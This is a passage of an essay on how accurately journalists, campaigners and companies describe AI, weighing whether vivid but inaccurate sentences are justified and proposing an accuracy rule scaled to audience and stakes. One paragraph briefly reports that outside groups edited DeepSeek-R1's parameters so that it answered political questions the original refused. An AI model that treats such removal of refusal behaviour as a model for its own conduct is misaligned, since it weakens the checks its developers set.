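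The European Union's AI Act addresses people's knowledge of AI but not the accuracy of public explanations. Article 4, as it took effect in February 2025, required companies that provide or use AI systems to take measures to give their staff "a sufficient level of AI literacy", taking into account the staff's knowledge and training and how they would use the system. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with a requirement that governments and the Commission itself encourage AI literacy. Legislators negotiated over the change in 2026, so the wording now in force may have changed. Neither the 2025 text nor the proposal sets a standard for journalists or campaigners, but matching an explanation to the people who will use it is a good idea for them too.

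### Whether urgent warnings need stronger sentences

Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone may regard careful wording as a luxury. Lepoutre makes the best philosophical case for that view, though his subject is science in general. In 1985, scientists reported severe thinning of the ozone layer over Antarctica. One paper on the subject had the word "hole" in its title, but a referee objected that some ozone remained, and the authors changed it to "decrease". "Hole" caught on anyway. A famous NASA picture also used one colour for a wide range of measurements, which made the thin area appear to have a sharp edge. Lepoutre argues that these inaccuracies helped the public grasp the important truth that the layer protecting them from radiation had a dangerous weakness.

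Lepoutre defends falsehoods of this kind only under certain conditions. The issue must be complex and pressing, the public must know little about it, and other influential speakers must be spreading confusion. People must gain more understanding than they lose, and there must be no accurate way to achieve the same result. The speakers must also be accountable to someone who can expose misuse, such as a committee of trained citizens.

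AI plausibly meets several of these conditions. The subject is complex, and Andreessen Horowitz told the UK Parliament that researchers had solved the black-box problem when they hadn't. But the seven inaccurate sentences are rarely necessary. "People design AI's training, not its inner workings" is only a few words longer than "AI is found, not designed", and it gives a worried listener just as much reason to worry. Lepoutre's argument also concerns educators who judge what is urgent by their audience's values, so it gives less support to a campaigner or company pursuing its own goals. Still, nobody has shown that the accurate sentences are as memorable as the inaccurate ones.

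Others think any deliberate falsehood is too risky, because people who discover it will stop believing the speaker. Lepoutre quotes the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, who wrote that scientists should avoid telling "noble lies; all lies, really". She was responding to Anthony Fauci, the American health official who had played down the value of masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic, partly to save them for health workers.

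Lepoutre replies that telling the truth can also reduce trust. If people think that disagreement is a sign of bad science, for example, scientists who are open about their disagreements may lose credibility. He adds that climate panels have long played down internal disagreements, yet trust in climate scientists remains fairly high. This is weak evidence, as he partly admits, because trust might have been even higher if the panels had been open. People are also more likely to discover a false claim about AI than one about ozone, since a reader who has heard that chatbots can't add can test one in a minute, while hardly anyone can measure ozone over Antarctica.

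Vivid sentences can also serve commercial interests. Salvaggio argues that a technology its makers don't control would just be "a shoddy system" if it didn't inspire awe. Intemann, in *Understanding the Problem of “Hype”*, defines hype as exaggerating the positive aspects of science in ways that undermine the goals of communicating it. "Nobody understands how AI works" is a borderline case, because it admits ignorance but may make a product sound powerful. Toomey and Elliott, in *Does science communication have its goals wrong?*, question whether science communication should aim to persuade the public and would rather help people use science for themselves.

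Writers who distrust vivid claims also make them. Salvaggio calls today's models "uneditable", but Lin describes independent groups that edited DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public parameters. The edited versions answered political questions that the original had refused, and their scores on other tests hardly fell. Salvaggio also writes that whatever appears most often in the training data appears most often in a model's text, which stops being true when later training rewards correct answers over common ones. A writer's motive is a good reason to check a sentence carefully, but it doesn't determine whether the sentence is true.

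### A rule that depends on audience and stakes

Suppose that 2% of listeners draw a false conclusion from a sentence. In a class of 30, that is fewer than one pupil on average, and the teacher will see the class again. Among five million television viewers, it is 100,000 people, and many of them will never hear a follow-up. A sensible rule should therefore allow a teacher more freedom than a broadcaster, and a broadcaster more than a witness before a parliament:

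1. Consider what the audience might decide after hearing the sentence, and remove any false conclusion that could affect the decision. Other inaccuracies can stay if they make the point clearer.
2. When saying what AI can or can't do, name the system and give the date.
3. In evidence to a court, parliament or regulator, say only what is literally true, and state its limits.
4. If a claim turns out to be false, correct it publicly in the place where it appeared.

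Explainers should describe how people used a model as well as name it. Lin cites a 2024 trial in which doctors who could use GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnosis than doctors without it, a difference that could have been chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In a later trial with the same cases, the doctor and the AI assessed each patient separately before the AI combined their views. Doctors then scored between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources. The claim that "GPT-4 barely helps doctors" fairly summarized the first trial but did not predict the results of the second.

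Under this rule, *60 Minutes* would have named PaLM and said that Google had shown it in 2022. CBS would also have corrected the transcript once it was clear that the training data included Bengali. Critics would have the same duty, so a lecturer who has told students that a chatbot's correct answers are "just by chance" should tell them when that turns out to be wrong.

The most serious objection to the rule is that it lets explainers decide whether their own errors matter. Anyone can check whether a sentence is literally true, but people will disagree about whether an error could affect a decision. A campaigner might say that exaggerating developers' ignorance does no harm because the danger is real anyway, and a company might similarly excuse exaggerating its control over a product.

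Asking readers what they conclude from a sentence will catch some misunderstandings but not all. If 20% of readers misunderstand it, a test with ten randomly chosen readers has an 89% chance of including at least one who does. If only 5% misunderstand it, the chance falls to 40%, so a small test can miss a mistake that would mislead thousands of viewers. When an explainer and a critic still disagree about whether an error matters, the explainer should use wording that is literally true, which often takes only an extra word or two. Competitors who ignore this rule will sometimes have the more memorable sentence.
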